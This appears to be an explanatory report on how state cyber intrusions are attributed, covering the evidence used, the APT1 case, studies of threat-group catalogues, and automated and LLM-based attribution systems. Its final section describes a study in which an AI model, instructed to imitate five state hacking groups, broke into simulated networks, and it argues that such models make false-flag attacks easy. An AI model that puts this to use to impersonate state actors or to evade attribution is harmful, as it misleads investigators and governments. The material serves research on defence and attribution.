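# Speed and confidence of technical attribution for state cyber intrusions

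## What it means to attribute an intrusion to a state

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for an intrusion into a network. Intruders range from amateurs and criminal gangs to the intelligence services and armed forces of states. State intruders matter most to other governments, which may want to respond with sanctions, criminal charges or operations of their own and must first decide against whom. How quickly and confidently anyone can know which state was responsible depends a good deal on what counts as knowing. An investigator may be certain that last year's intruder has returned without knowing which country he works for, and a government may be certain of the country for a year before it tells anyone.

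### The levels of an answer

Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator who used it, and to the adversary who is ultimately responsible. For intrusions by states, a finer division is useful. At the lowest level, an investigator links an intrusion to the attacker behind an earlier one without naming anyone. For instance, the timing of keystrokes may be unique to one person, but Lin points out that an investigator who has no database of known typists learns only that the same person carried out both intrusions. The next level is the country the attacker works from or for, followed by the organisation, such as an intelligence service or a military unit, and then the individuals at the keyboard. The state's legal responsibility is a separate question, which depends on whose orders or interests those individuals served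 and on how the law treats that.

Lin's hypothetical intrusion shows how attribution can be certain at one level and uncertain at the next. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is eighty-four. The intruder, George, reached her machine from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group headed by Sergey. Sergey is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan complained to Sergey over dinner about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but they did not talk about hacking.

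Investigators can be sure of Karen's computer early on, because the logs in San Francisco hold its address. They are much less sure of anything behind it. On her machine they may find malware that periodically contacts an address in Greece, and old records may show that mostly Chinese hackers have used that malware. An intelligence agency that has infiltrated a Chinese discussion forum may find that George posted a question about security at the San Francisco site eight days before the attack. This evidence points to George, though someone else could have stolen his login. Even if a camera had recorded him typing and identified him beyond doubt, investigators would still not know which state to hold responsible. He was in Greece and has a Chinese passport, and the only government officer with a known grievance is Russian. More logs would not settle the question. In Lin's view, states have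 no agreed rule for such a case, so choosing a responsible party depends on political judgement as well as the facts.

Investigators can also be more certain of the organisation behind an intrusion than of the individuals. In 2013 Mandiant, a US security company, published a report on a group it called APT1, which had spied on a broad range of victims since 2006. According to Lin, Mandiant traced much of the intrusion traffic to internet addresses in Shanghai, found keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and noticed that the victims' industries matched those China had declared strategic. It then found a unit of the People's Liberation Army, Unit 61398, with a similar mission and similar resources in the same part of the city. Mandiant said it had high confidence that APT1 and the unit belonged together. It had also traced several online personas within the group, but was far less certain of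 the real names behind them.

Legal responsibility requires a different standard of proof. SWP's *Attribution* (2021), a Berlin research institute's study of European Union cyber sanctions, separates technical attribution (what the traces show) from political attribution (a government's decision to blame someone, in public or through private diplomatic channels) and legal attribution. In July 2020 the EU imposed travel bans and asset freezes on Russian, Chinese and North Korean citizens over several intrusions. People on the sanctions list can challenge their listing before the European Court of Justice, so the evidence has to stand up in court, where secret intelligence is of limited use. A government that only names another state in a press release does not have to meet that test. A case against an officer is also not a case against the state that employs him, because the law treats individual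 and state responsibility separately.

What an investigator needs to identify depends on who will use the finding. A company defending its network may only need to recognise a returning attacker, while a prosecutor needs the names of the people involved. A government that hopes to deter another government needs to know which state was responsible, but may not need individual names.

### Traces, habits and group labels

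Investigators recognise a returning attacker mostly by indicators of compromise and by TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures). An indicator of compromise is a specific trace of an intrusion, such as a domain name, an IP address or a file hash (a short string computed from a file's contents that identifies it). TTPs are an attacker's habits, such as how they get in and what they do once inside. Investigators collect the indicators from the affected machines and compare them with the habits and tools they have seen in earlier intrusions.

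A match on one indicator proves little. The security vendor TrendAI warns in its *Threat Attribution Framework*, which describes the company's own method, that even several matches may not be enough, because any attacker can reuse infrastructure, buy malware or copy another attacker's lures. Hacker groups also reuse one another's malware, as SWP notes, and an attacker can set a system language to mislead investigators.

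When analysts judge that one actor carried out a set of intrusions, they label the set and track it as a threat group. Companies differ in how strict they are about this. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts intrusion activity into activity clusters, temporary groups and formally named actors, and scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility. A cluster becomes a temporary group only when the researcher is confident that a single actor is involved, and every cluster must go through that stage before Unit 42 formally names an actor. A threat group is therefore a hypothesis about authorship, and later evidence can merge two groups or split one. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* places this kind of work, which it calls behavioural attribution, at one end of a scale and naming a person or organisation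 at the other.

One group may have many names. The actor that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. The names differ partly because of commercial history and partly because each company watches different networks and defines groups from what it sees there. In June 2025, Microsoft and its competitor CrowdStrike published a joint table of equivalent names (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By then they had reconciled more than 80 aliases, according to CrowdStrike figures in SecurityBrief Asia. Microsoft's Volt Typhoon, for example, is CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda. CrowdStrike considers a single universal naming standard impractical. Some of the names also indicate a country. Blizzard and Bear stand for Russia, and Typhoon and Panda stand for China, so a reader who sees one of these names is being given an attribution to a country, often without the evidence for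 it.

### Three clocks

The time it takes to attribute an intrusion consists of three consecutive periods. The first, which the security industry calls dwell time, runs from the intruder's entry to the intrusion's detection. The second runs from detection to private attribution, when investigators or a government have reached a conclusion but have not yet published it. The third runs from private to public attribution.

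In a hypothetical case, an intruder enters a network on 1 March. The victim notices on 1 September, an intelligence agency settles on a state on 1 December, and its government names that state the following 1 June. Detection took six months, the agency's conclusion another three, and the public statement another six. Attribution could fairly be said to have taken three months (from detection to the agency's conclusion), nine (from detection to the public statement), or fifteen (from entry to the public statement). If a security company had already blamed the same state on 1 October, seven months from entry or one month from detection would also be correct.

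Published figures differ in this way. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, measures the time from the start of an incident to a public attribution by anyone, including companies, officials who leak to the press, and attackers who claim their own work. By this measure, most attributions come within four months. SWP measures from the incident to the adoption of EU sanctions and finds that this takes months, if not years. The two findings are compatible. States seldom claim their own spying, and EuRepoC notes that official and legal attributions tend to take longer than attackers' own claims, so the faster figure is a poor guide for a government's response to a state.

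From here on, attribution lag means the time from an intrusion's discovery to a government's public attribution, unless another start or end point is given. It combines the second and third clocks, which outsiders can rarely separate because governments seldom reveal when they reached a conclusion. There may be no single moment when they did, since certainty tends to grow with time and analytic effort. A government may be sure which country was responsible months before it is sure which unit was.

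Any of the clocks may also never stop. An intrusion that leaves no clues prompts no investigation, so there is nothing to attribute. A government may also know who was responsible and say nothing. After intruders stole tens of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, most observers blamed the Chinese government, but *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) found that the US government had still not publicly accused it. A government that stays silent in public can still complain or retaliate in private. For a state weighing the risk of retaliation, the second clock may therefore matter more than the third, although the second is the hardest for outsiders to measure.

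### Confidence and likelihood

US intelligence agencies express doubt on two scales. One is likelihood, the chance that a statement is true. The other is confidence, which concerns how good the grounds for the judgement are. The rules stand in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, better known by its number, ICD 203. For likelihood it gives analysts two sets of seven terms, each tied to a range of percentages:

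| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

When an analyst writes that a state "likely" carried out an intrusion, the analyst is allowing a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it did not, which is more doubt than many readers would suppose.

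Confidence levels (low, moderate or high) have no percentages attached. Under the directive, they may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. An agency whose only source is an informant not yet proven reliable, who names State A, might judge State A likely responsible but hold that judgement with low confidence, because one new report could overturn it. Another agency might have years of good intercepts showing that two services share the tools in question and that either could have used them. It could put the odds for each at roughly even and have high confidence in that estimate. "High confidence" therefore does not mean "95 per cent likely". ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two.

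In practice, likelihood and confidence are harder to separate. A National Intelligence University research paper (2024), with information up to April 2019, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because such poor grounds don't justify near certainty. The paper's main criticism is that ICD 203 never defined the three confidence levels. Agencies agreed on the names but not on the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of sources, while only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The difference over deception is a problem for attribution because the adversary may have planted the evidence. Two agencies with the same evidence could assign different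 confidence levels because only one had considered that possibility.

Confidence is expressed even less uniformly outside the US agencies. Davis and colleagues reviewed a set of well-known cases and found no universal confidence metric among the companies and governments that had investigated them. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that the governments it examined had stated a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances. Readers cannot tell from the wording of an unqualified public accusation whether the accuser was nearly certain or much less confident.

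### Model weights

One possible target of such a theft is the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief avoids most of the expense and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, observe that weights are easier to guard than know-how because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting them from the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security and warns that a theft could erase years of technological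 advantage. If defences may fail against a determined state, the remaining hope is to deter it, which requires the state to expect its victim to find out who did it. Lin argues more generally that deterrence is possible because an attacker can never be fully confident of staying hidden. Whether the risk of being identified is large enough to deter the theft of weights is hard to observe directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the evidence has to come from earlier thefts and intrusions by states.

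## How investigators get from traces to a named state

An investigation usually starts with a few suspicious files or connections and no suspect. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe three layers of work that lead to a named culprit. Forensic specialists establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine those findings with other information, such as the political background, into competing explanations of the operation. Senior officials and analysts then judge who was responsible and why. Sometimes an intelligence service hears of an operation first, and the technicians then know what to look for.

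In a 2018 guide to cyber attribution, ODNI estimated that the work often takes weeks or months. US agencies could sometimes attribute an operation within hours, but their accuracy and confidence depended on the available data.

### Collecting the evidence

Saha, Mattei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 security practitioners for *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats* about how they investigate such intrusions. The practitioners start by copying memory and disks from the victim's machines and gathering logs and network traffic, which they use to reconstruct what the intruder did. TaoSecurity's *Attribution Using 20 Characteristics* (2010) is a practitioner's list of what to compare between intrusions, including the exploit (the code that takes advantage of a flaw), how the intruder keeps access, and how the intruder packages data before sending it out of the network.

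The malware then leads investigators outside the victim's network, because it usually contacts a command-and-control server, a machine from which the intruder sends it instructions. Rid and Buchanan point out that what investigators can learn from this server depends on how the intruder got it. If he hijacked it, its owner may have noticed nothing. If he rented it, the hosting company may have registration details and logs. If he owns and maintains it himself, it may reveal where he works.

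No single party sees all the evidence. The victim sees one intrusion, and a hosting company sees one part of the attacker's equipment. A security company can compare evidence from many customers. One analyst told Saha and colleagues that an email filtering service showed how many other organisations had received the same message, which helped to tell a targeted lure from bulk spam. Intelligence services can also intercept calls and emails among the people who ordered an operation. Rid and Buchanan consider a wide range of sources, which intelligence officers call a wide aperture, one of the main reasons why states with capable intelligence agencies attribute intrusions better than companies do.

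The main kinds of evidence differ in how easily an attacker can fake them and in who can see them. The ratings below are based on practitioners' experience and on reasoning about what a forger would need, not on measured error rates.

| Evidence | What it can show | How easily an attacker can change or fake it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses and domain names | Equipment shared between intrusions; sometimes the operator's location | Easily, by renting or hijacking machines elsewhere | Victim, hosting or cloud provider, security company |
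| Malware code | A common author or supplier | Easily for public tools; with difficulty for private source code | Victim, security company |
| Language and system settings | The language of a developer or operator | Easily | Victim, security company |
| Working hours | Time zone and weekly routine | Easily, though keeping it up is a burden | Victim, provider, security company |
| TTPs | The same group at work again | With some difficulty, since habits persist | Victim, security company |
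| Choice of targets | Whose interests the theft serves | At a cost, since the attacker must spend effort on decoys | Anyone with a view of many victims |
| Operators' mistakes | A real name, address or account | Possible to stage | Whoever holds the logs or account records |
| Intercepts, informants, access to the attacker's systems | Who gave the orders and who carried them out | With difficulty, unless the attacker knows who is watching | Intelligence services |

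### Linking one intrusion to another

Investigators next look for earlier intrusions by the same attacker. Thirteen of the 15 practitioners stressed the value of records of past cases. Eleven described looking up malware on public services such as VirusTotal, which collects suspicious files. The simplest check compares file hashes, but a file's hash changes if the attacker alters a single character, so analysts also use hashes that survive small changes. One example is the import hash, which depends on the functions a program imports from other software. Two different files that do similar things may have the same import hash. An analyst who finds such a match can take both programs apart and compare the style and logic of the code.

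Matching code is strong evidence when few people could have had it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with a spying program called Duqu. The security company Symantec concluded that Duqu's creators had access to Stuxnet's source code, not just the finished program that victims could capture. This links the makers of the two programs but doesn't identify their country.

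Shared code can also mislead, because groups may have a common supplier. One analyst told Saha and colleagues that a single company had developed malware for about ten Chinese groups. Investigators who found that malware could be fairly sure that the intruder was Chinese without knowing which group was responsible.

A match in code is more persuasive if the infrastructure matches too. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied malware called GLASSES that shared a command-and-control server with a sample of GOGGLES, a program Mandiant had linked to APT1. Because the two programs were similar, Citizen Lab judged that GLASSES might be a variant of GOGGLES.

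Some intruders now leave little code to compare. Four of the practitioners described attackers who use tools already on the victim's system, a practice known as living off the land. The attacker's habits then matter more. ODNI's guide ranks tradecraft, an attacker's habitual behaviour, as the most important indicator because habits are harder to change than tools. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* likewise argues that attackers replace their tools and servers but tend to keep working in familiar ways.

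Many analysts organise these comparisons with the Diamond Model, which, as TrendAI explains, breaks an intrusion into adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. Suppose two intrusions involve the same custom program and the same server, but one victim is a shipping company and the other a ministry. The match on capability and infrastructure suggests a single attacker with broad interests, but the analyst still can't identify the adversary. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a paper on how security companies describe attackers, says that the way each company groups intrusions varies with its incentives as well as the networks it watches.

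### Inferring the country

To get from a group to a country, analysts ask who would want the stolen material. Credit card numbers suggest criminals, while military plans suggest an intelligence agency. Malware from the Ouroboros operation contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Material on either subject would be useful to several governments but of little use to an ordinary thief.

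Language can further narrow the list of suspects. In 2014 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published an analysis of malware called Careto, which had command-and-control servers in countries as far apart as Malaysia and Austria. The developers' machines had Spanish settings, and the code contained slang that Kaspersky's researchers thought very uncommon for a non-native speaker. Even if those clues were genuine, they would fit some twenty Spanish-speaking countries. Rid and Buchanan also consider language clues relatively easy to fake.

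Working hours have a similar weakness. CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to attackers in Russia because they had compiled most of their software (turned its code into usable programs) during the Russian working day. However, anyone can change a computer's clock, and neighbouring countries keep similar hours. Investigators learn more from a whole routine than from a time zone. One practitioner, for example, recalled North Korean operators who worked from nine to nine, six days a week.

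Twelve of the 15 practitioners used IP addresses, domains or command-and-control servers to infer a country. But some practitioners called this evidence unreliable, because an attacker can rent a new machine almost anywhere and may use public services shared by thousands of innocent customers. Addresses are useful for finding further evidence, but on their own they are a weak basis for accusing a state.

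The most convincing published evidence that Rid and Buchanan examined came from operators who had made mistakes or had not considered what traces their methods would leave. For example, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once revealed his real IP address by forgetting to connect through the anonymising service Tor before he entered a chat system that the FBI had compromised. Rid and Buchanan argue that attackers reliably make mistakes, but they expect fewer from experienced operators with standard procedures. An able intelligence service is therefore less likely than a lone activist to make a mistake that reveals its identity.

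Analysts can fill gaps in the evidence with their own expectations. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that Saudi Shia activists carried out a destructive attack. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed it, even if nothing connected the activists to Tehran. When the stakes are high enough, a second team can repeat the analysis to look for such assumptions.

### Identifying the unit and the people

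Unlike soldiers, intruders wear no uniform, so investigators may need to identify a person before they can identify his employer. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a CrowdStrike researcher, started with the handle "cpyy", which someone had used in a series of breaches. Registration data connected it to a Chen Ping. Hartley then found blogs and an online photo album with a folder named "office", which held pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. He used the pictures to work out a location in Shanghai, which turned out to be the headquarters of the Chinese army's Unit 61486.

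Rid and Buchanan found Hartley's evidence convincing, but staff they spoke to at the security companies FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas. This kind of attribution can fail if a single link in the evidence is wrong. If someone else had registered the domains in Chen's name, the photographs would show where Chen worked but nothing about the intruder.

Governments have other ways to find the people responsible. Prosecutors can require companies in their jurisdiction to hand over account records and server logs, and intelligence services can use sources unconnected with the victim's network. In 1998 US investigators discovered a series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA, universities and other organisations, later known as Moonlight Maze. The case initially overwhelmed the FBI. In early 1999 the Defense Department began to help, and its analysts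 added intercepted communications and human sources to the forensic data. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan write that with these sources the investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

An intelligence service already inside the attacker's network can skip most of these steps. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014. By their account, the AIVD could watch the group's operations and had access to a security camera near its workroom in Moscow, which let it compare the people entering and leaving with known Russian intelligence officers. When the group attacked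 the US State Department later that year, the Dutch could warn the Americans during the attack. If the account is right, the AIVD had done the slow part of attribution before the intrusion began. Few victims can count on this, because an allied service must already have chosen the right group to watch.

### From APT1 to five named officers

Investigators took several years to trace APT1 from malware on victims' machines to named individuals. In January 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might have authorised such intrusions, but that no one could determine how far it was involved. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) revised that assessment and named a military unit. By then the company had observed the group's intrusions into 141 organisations, going back to 2006. Some of the group's tools helped distinguish it, including GETMAIL and MAPIGET, two email-stealing programs that Mandiant had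 not seen any other group use.

The evidence for China came largely from watching the operators at work. Over two years, Mandiant recorded them logging in remotely to their attack servers 1,905 times. In 97 per cent of these sessions, the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The logins came from 832 IP addresses, of which 817 were in China. Mandiant also found that the operators had used a relay tool to reach victims from 614 addresses, all but one of which belonged to four address blocks in Shanghai.

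These counts are weaker evidence than they look. When the report appeared, Ullrich (2013) pointed out in *APT1, Unit 61398 and are state sponsored attacks real* that attackers frequently work through chains of hijacked machines, so an address may belong to another victim. If a foreign service had been routing its work through Shanghai, all 1,905 logins could have carried the same false clue, and the later ones would have added little to the first. However, the service would have had to keep up the pretence through years of daily work. Ullrich considered Mandiant's evidence conclusive.

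Mandiant used public sources on the Chinese army to identify the unit. Unit 61398 was partly based in Shanghai's Pudong New Area, and two of the group's four main networks served that area. The unit required its staff to know English, and 87 per cent of the victims were headquartered in countries where English is the native language. China Telecom had given the unit special fibre-optic lines in the name of national defence. Mandiant estimated from the size of the unit's buildings that it employed hundreds and perhaps thousands of people, which was consistent with a group that appeared to run more than 1,000 servers.

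None of this evidence shows that an operator worked inside the unit's building. Mandiant conceded that a second secret organisation with similar resources and a similar task might have been running a years-long espionage campaign just outside the unit's gates, though it thought this unlikely.

Mandiant described three of the group's online personas. "UglyGorilla" registered domains and wrote malware for the group, and publicly expressed interest in China's "cyber troops" in January 2004. "DOTA" opened dozens of email accounts for phishing and gave a Shanghai telephone number. "SuperHard" disclosed that he was in Pudong, but other groups also used his malware, so writing it was weaker evidence that he belonged to this one.

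In May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant's report, the US Justice Department charged five serving officers of Unit 61398 with computer fraud, economic espionage and other offences. Prosecutors identified one of them, Wang Dong, as UglyGorilla. They listed six victims in western Pennsylvania and described what the officers had allegedly stolen and when. According to the charges, the officers had set their infrastructure to check for instructions only during weekday business hours in Shanghai, with a break at lunchtime.

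The indictment contained less forensic detail than Mandiant's report. Rid and Buchanan took its wording to imply that the government could produce the underlying addresses, emails and malware samples if it had to. Readers had to trust that it could, because a court examines such evidence only if the case goes to trial. The group's unit was publicly named about seven years after its first known intrusions, and individuals were charged after about eight. US agencies may have known much earlier, so those figures do not show how long the analysis took.

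### Why companies often stop before the country

Most victims have no need to charge anyone. Saha and colleagues found that practitioners worked through up to three decisions. They first ask whether an incident is an advanced persistent threat (APT), the industry term for a skilled and patient attacker with chosen targets. If it is, they identify the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to learn where else in the network to look. They try to establish which country was responsible last, and only if the organisation wants to know. One research director said this question "comes right at the end, if at all". Seven of the 15 practitioners said that victims initially care more about the extent of an intrusion than about who was behind it.

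Four practitioners described cases in which the country behind an intrusion does matter during the response. One imagined defending a Ukrainian network against two intruders at once. The Russians would probably try to destroy the network and the Chinese to stay and collect information, so the defender should stop the Russians first. A quick guess of moderate quality is useful there, but a public accusation requires much more certainty. Several interviewees warned that a wrong accusation could lead to legal trouble or diplomatic conflict.

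Companies often respond to routine malware by wiping and reformatting the affected machines, which removes evidence that a government investigator might want later. If a company mistakes a state's intrusion for routine malware, the best evidence may be gone before anyone tries to identify the state.

The interviews reveal little about how governments approach attribution. Twelve of the 15 participants worked in industry, two for governments and one for a non-profit organisation, and most were in the United States or Europe. Saha and colleagues caution against generalising from how many people mentioned a point, because they did not ask everyone every follow-up question. The two government employees were a security analyst and the head of a threat operations team, and nothing in their job descriptions suggests that they collected foreign intelligence. People whose job is to remove an intruder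 showed little interest in which country was responsible, but intelligence services may be more interested, and they can spend months on a case after the victim has recovered. The interviews also cannot show how quickly or confidently a service with intercepts and informants reaches its conclusions. One participant did not know whether governments used security companies' attributions or asked the US National Security Agency to redo the work.

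## Tests of whether technical traces identify the attacker

Investigators give more weight to an attacker's habits and custom tools than to addresses and file hashes, because habits and tools are harder to replace. But a habit identifies an attacker only if other attackers don't share it. Researchers have begun to measure how often attackers share habits, and to test whether software can identify the attacker from the same evidence.

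### Habits that only one group has

Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, counted the threat groups with at least one behaviour that the records link to no other group. They used two public catalogues that draw on published threat reports. ATT&CK, run by the US non-profit MITRE, covers 152 groups and lists the techniques and software each has used. Malpedia, hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, covers 800 groups and far more software but does not list techniques. After matching aliases, the researchers had 807 distinct groups.

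Only 52 of the ATT&CK groups (34 per cent) used a technique that no other group used. Many techniques are too common to identify an attacker. For example, 79 groups have got a user to open a malicious file. Software was more distinctive. Excluding general-purpose tools, 111 ATT&CK groups (73 per cent) had a program that no other group used, but in Malpedia the figure was only 24 per cent. Saha and colleagues then merged the catalogues and searched the underlying reports for further techniques and for the software flaws each group had exploited. Even then, 64 per cent of the groups had no exclusive behaviour. They conclude that behavioural profiles are a doubtful replacement for indicators of compromise.

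The 64 per cent includes 389 groups, out of 807, that have no recorded behaviour in the merged catalogue. Only 127 groups have recorded behaviour but none that is exclusive to them. The last column of this table, calculated from the researchers' counts, leaves out the groups with no data.

| Evidence | Groups in catalogue | Groups with any data | Groups with an exclusive trait | Share of all groups | Share of groups with data |
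|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques, ATT&CK | 152 | 148 | 52 | 34% | 35% |
| Techniques, both catalogues and their reports | 807 | 242 | 68 | 8% | 28% |
| Software, ATT&CK | 152 | 138 | 111 | 73% | 80% |
| Software, Malpedia | 800 | 220 | 192 | 24% | 87% |
| All evidence, both catalogues and their reports | 807 | 418 | 291 | 36% | 70% |

Malpedia's low figure for software therefore comes from groups with no recorded software. Among groups that have any, exclusive programs are slightly more common than in ATT&CK. Techniques identify groups less well on either measure. When the researchers added techniques from the reports, the number of groups with an exclusive technique rose from 52 to 68, but their share of groups with any recorded technique fell from 35 to 28 per cent.

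The last column is probably too favourable. A behaviour can look exclusive to one group because nobody has reported another group using it. For example, ATT&CK links network denial of service, a common way of knocking a system offline, only to the Russian group APT28, so an analyst who took that entry literally would attribute every such attack to Russia.

A group without an exclusive habit may still have an unusual combination of habits. Suppose a catalogue has 150 groups and an intruder uses four techniques, each used by a fifth of the groups. If groups chose their techniques independently, the expected number of groups using all four would be 150 × (1/5)⁴, or 0.24. A group with a record of using all four would then be a strong suspect, even though each technique would be weak evidence alone. Saha and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the ATT&CK groups in pairs.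 For each pair, they divided the number of techniques that both groups used by the number that at least one used. The average was 0.07, and only 12 pairs reached 0.4.

However, groups do not choose techniques independently. Those that email malicious links are almost always the same ones that rely on users to click them, so an analyst who counts both techniques is counting one clue twice. Incomplete records also make groups look less alike than they are. The more traits an analyst requires for a match, the more likely an intruder is to not show one of them, leaving the attack unattributed. The researchers did not test how often combinations would identify the right group.

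Some of the overlap between groups matters less if the question is which state was responsible. For example, the catalogues link a program called ShadowPad to seven groups, but according to reports that Saha and colleagues cite, the groups that privately share it are Chinese.

### Automated attribution

Several research teams have trained software to name the group behind an attack. Kanwal, Noor and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Threat Hunting*, report 95 per cent accuracy for a system that searches threat reports for clusters of words describing attack patterns. They review earlier systems with similar scores, including one that reached 86.5 per cent on 12 groups and another that reached 95 per cent on 10. Choosing among 10 groups is much easier than choosing among 150, and a classifier trained on only 10 will name one of them even if the intruder belongs to another group.

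Rani and Shukla (2025) set a harder task for their system, AURA, which uses large language models to search a library of 2,199 threat reports for passages relevant to a new case. AURA then names the most likely group and country and explains its choice. They tested it on 30 reports that appeared after the models' training data ended, and switched off web search so that it could not look up the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted details such as techniques, malware, addresses and dates from each report, and AURA based its attribution on these.

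When GPT-4o also made the final decision, AURA's first choice of group was correct in 19 of the 30 cases (63 per cent), and its first choice of country in 26 (87 per cent). When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the final decision, AURA chose the right group less often, but the right country was among its first two choices in every case.

AURA sometimes confused groups from the same country. It attributed an APT28 campaign to APT29, another Russian group, and a campaign by North Korea's Lazarus Group to Kimsuky, which is also North Korean. Either mistake would matter little to a government that only wanted to know which state to hold responsible. It would matter more to a prosecutor, who might charge the wrong officers, since APT28 belongs to Russian military intelligence and APT29 to the foreign intelligence service.

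These scores are generous because Rani and Shukla ran each case three times and counted it as correct if any of the three answers was right. An investigator would not know which answer to believe. The sample is also small. Even if each case had been run only once, 26 correct answers out of 30 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 70 to 95 per cent.

The test scored answers against attributions published by security companies, so it measured agreement with those companies. It also left out much of the work of attribution. In the case that Rani and Shukla describe in detail, the input included Crimson RAT, a program that analysts already associate with the group APT36. An investigator in a victim's network first has to find and recognise the program.

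Other systems examine the malware itself. DeepAPT, for example, runs a sample in an isolated environment and uses a neural network to classify the resulting log, which it treats as ordinary text. Kanwal and colleagues report 95.2 per cent accuracy for another malware attribution system. Even a perfect match would only link an intrusion to the malware's usual owner or author, and the attacker may have bought or stolen the program.

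### Following a group across campaigns

A group that is hard to recognise from one intrusion might be easier to recognise after several. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) tested this in a simulation. The ARCANE system relies on beacons, which are trackers hidden in decoy files. When a thief opens a file, its beacon contacts the defender and reveals something about the thief's machine, such as its time zone, its language setting or whether it connects through Tor. The system reduces all the contacts from a campaign to 24 numbers, compares these with earlier campaigns and updates the probability that each known group was responsible.

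Weinberg invented eight state groups from four countries, based on published profiles of real groups, and generated 96 campaigns. The ARCANE method named the right group 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. A simpler method that compared each campaign with an average profile of each group was right 43.2 per cent of the time, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

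ARCANE's confidence in its answers was also very low. Weinberg reports an average of 0.137 in the main results and roughly 0.15 to 0.20 in a month-by-month analysis, far below the 0.85 threshold for a high-confidence attribution. With eight equally likely suspects, each would start at 0.125, so the system had gained almost no information about who the attacker was.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.848 between two campaigns by the same group and 0.802 between campaigns by different groups. Without its discount for older evidence, ARCANE converts a similarity *s* into a likelihood of 0.50 + 0.45*s*, so the right group scores about 0.88 and each wrong group about 0.86. With these scores, the rest of Weinberg's formula raises the right group's probability from 12.5 per cent to only about 12.8 per cent for a typical campaign.

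Accuracy did not improve when Weinberg required more past campaigns before each attribution, even though small gains could have added up over many campaigns. This may be partly because the published algorithm carries probabilities over from one campaign to the next, even though a different group may be responsible for the next campaign.

The simulation is weak evidence about real groups because Weinberg chose how similar the invented ones would be. All eight were highly sophisticated and had overlapping habits, and the two most alike, with a similarity of 0.99, were both Chinese. The 24 numbers also left out the choice of victims, whether activity followed working hours and holidays, and the reuse of particular servers and networks, all of which Weinberg suggests adding. Mandiant's case against APT1 relied heavily on the victims' industries and on networks in Shanghai, so ARCANE lacked some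 of the evidence that has worked best in practice.

Accuracy barely changed when the simulated groups tried harder to hide. Weinberg concludes that defenders can use beacons without worrying that attackers will adapt. But the system was already wrong most of the time, so hiding could not lower its accuracy much, and it might have more effect on a better system.

### One AI model playing five state groups

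Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, make the more radical claim that AI is causing the "collapse" of attribution based on TTPs. They instructed one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to behave like each of five state groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. The model attacked two simulated networks, one based on a company and the other on a military exercise. An AI defended each network, and the researchers tested two models as defenders, making 20 runs in all. The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs, but the defences largely held in the ten military runs.

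The researchers compared the techniques observed in the ten company runs with the ATT&CK page for the group the model was imitating. Precision, the share of observed techniques that appear on that page, ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus (21 of 38) to 80 per cent for APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues argue that anyone with a suitable model could be mistaken for a state group, and that false flags would become trivially easy.

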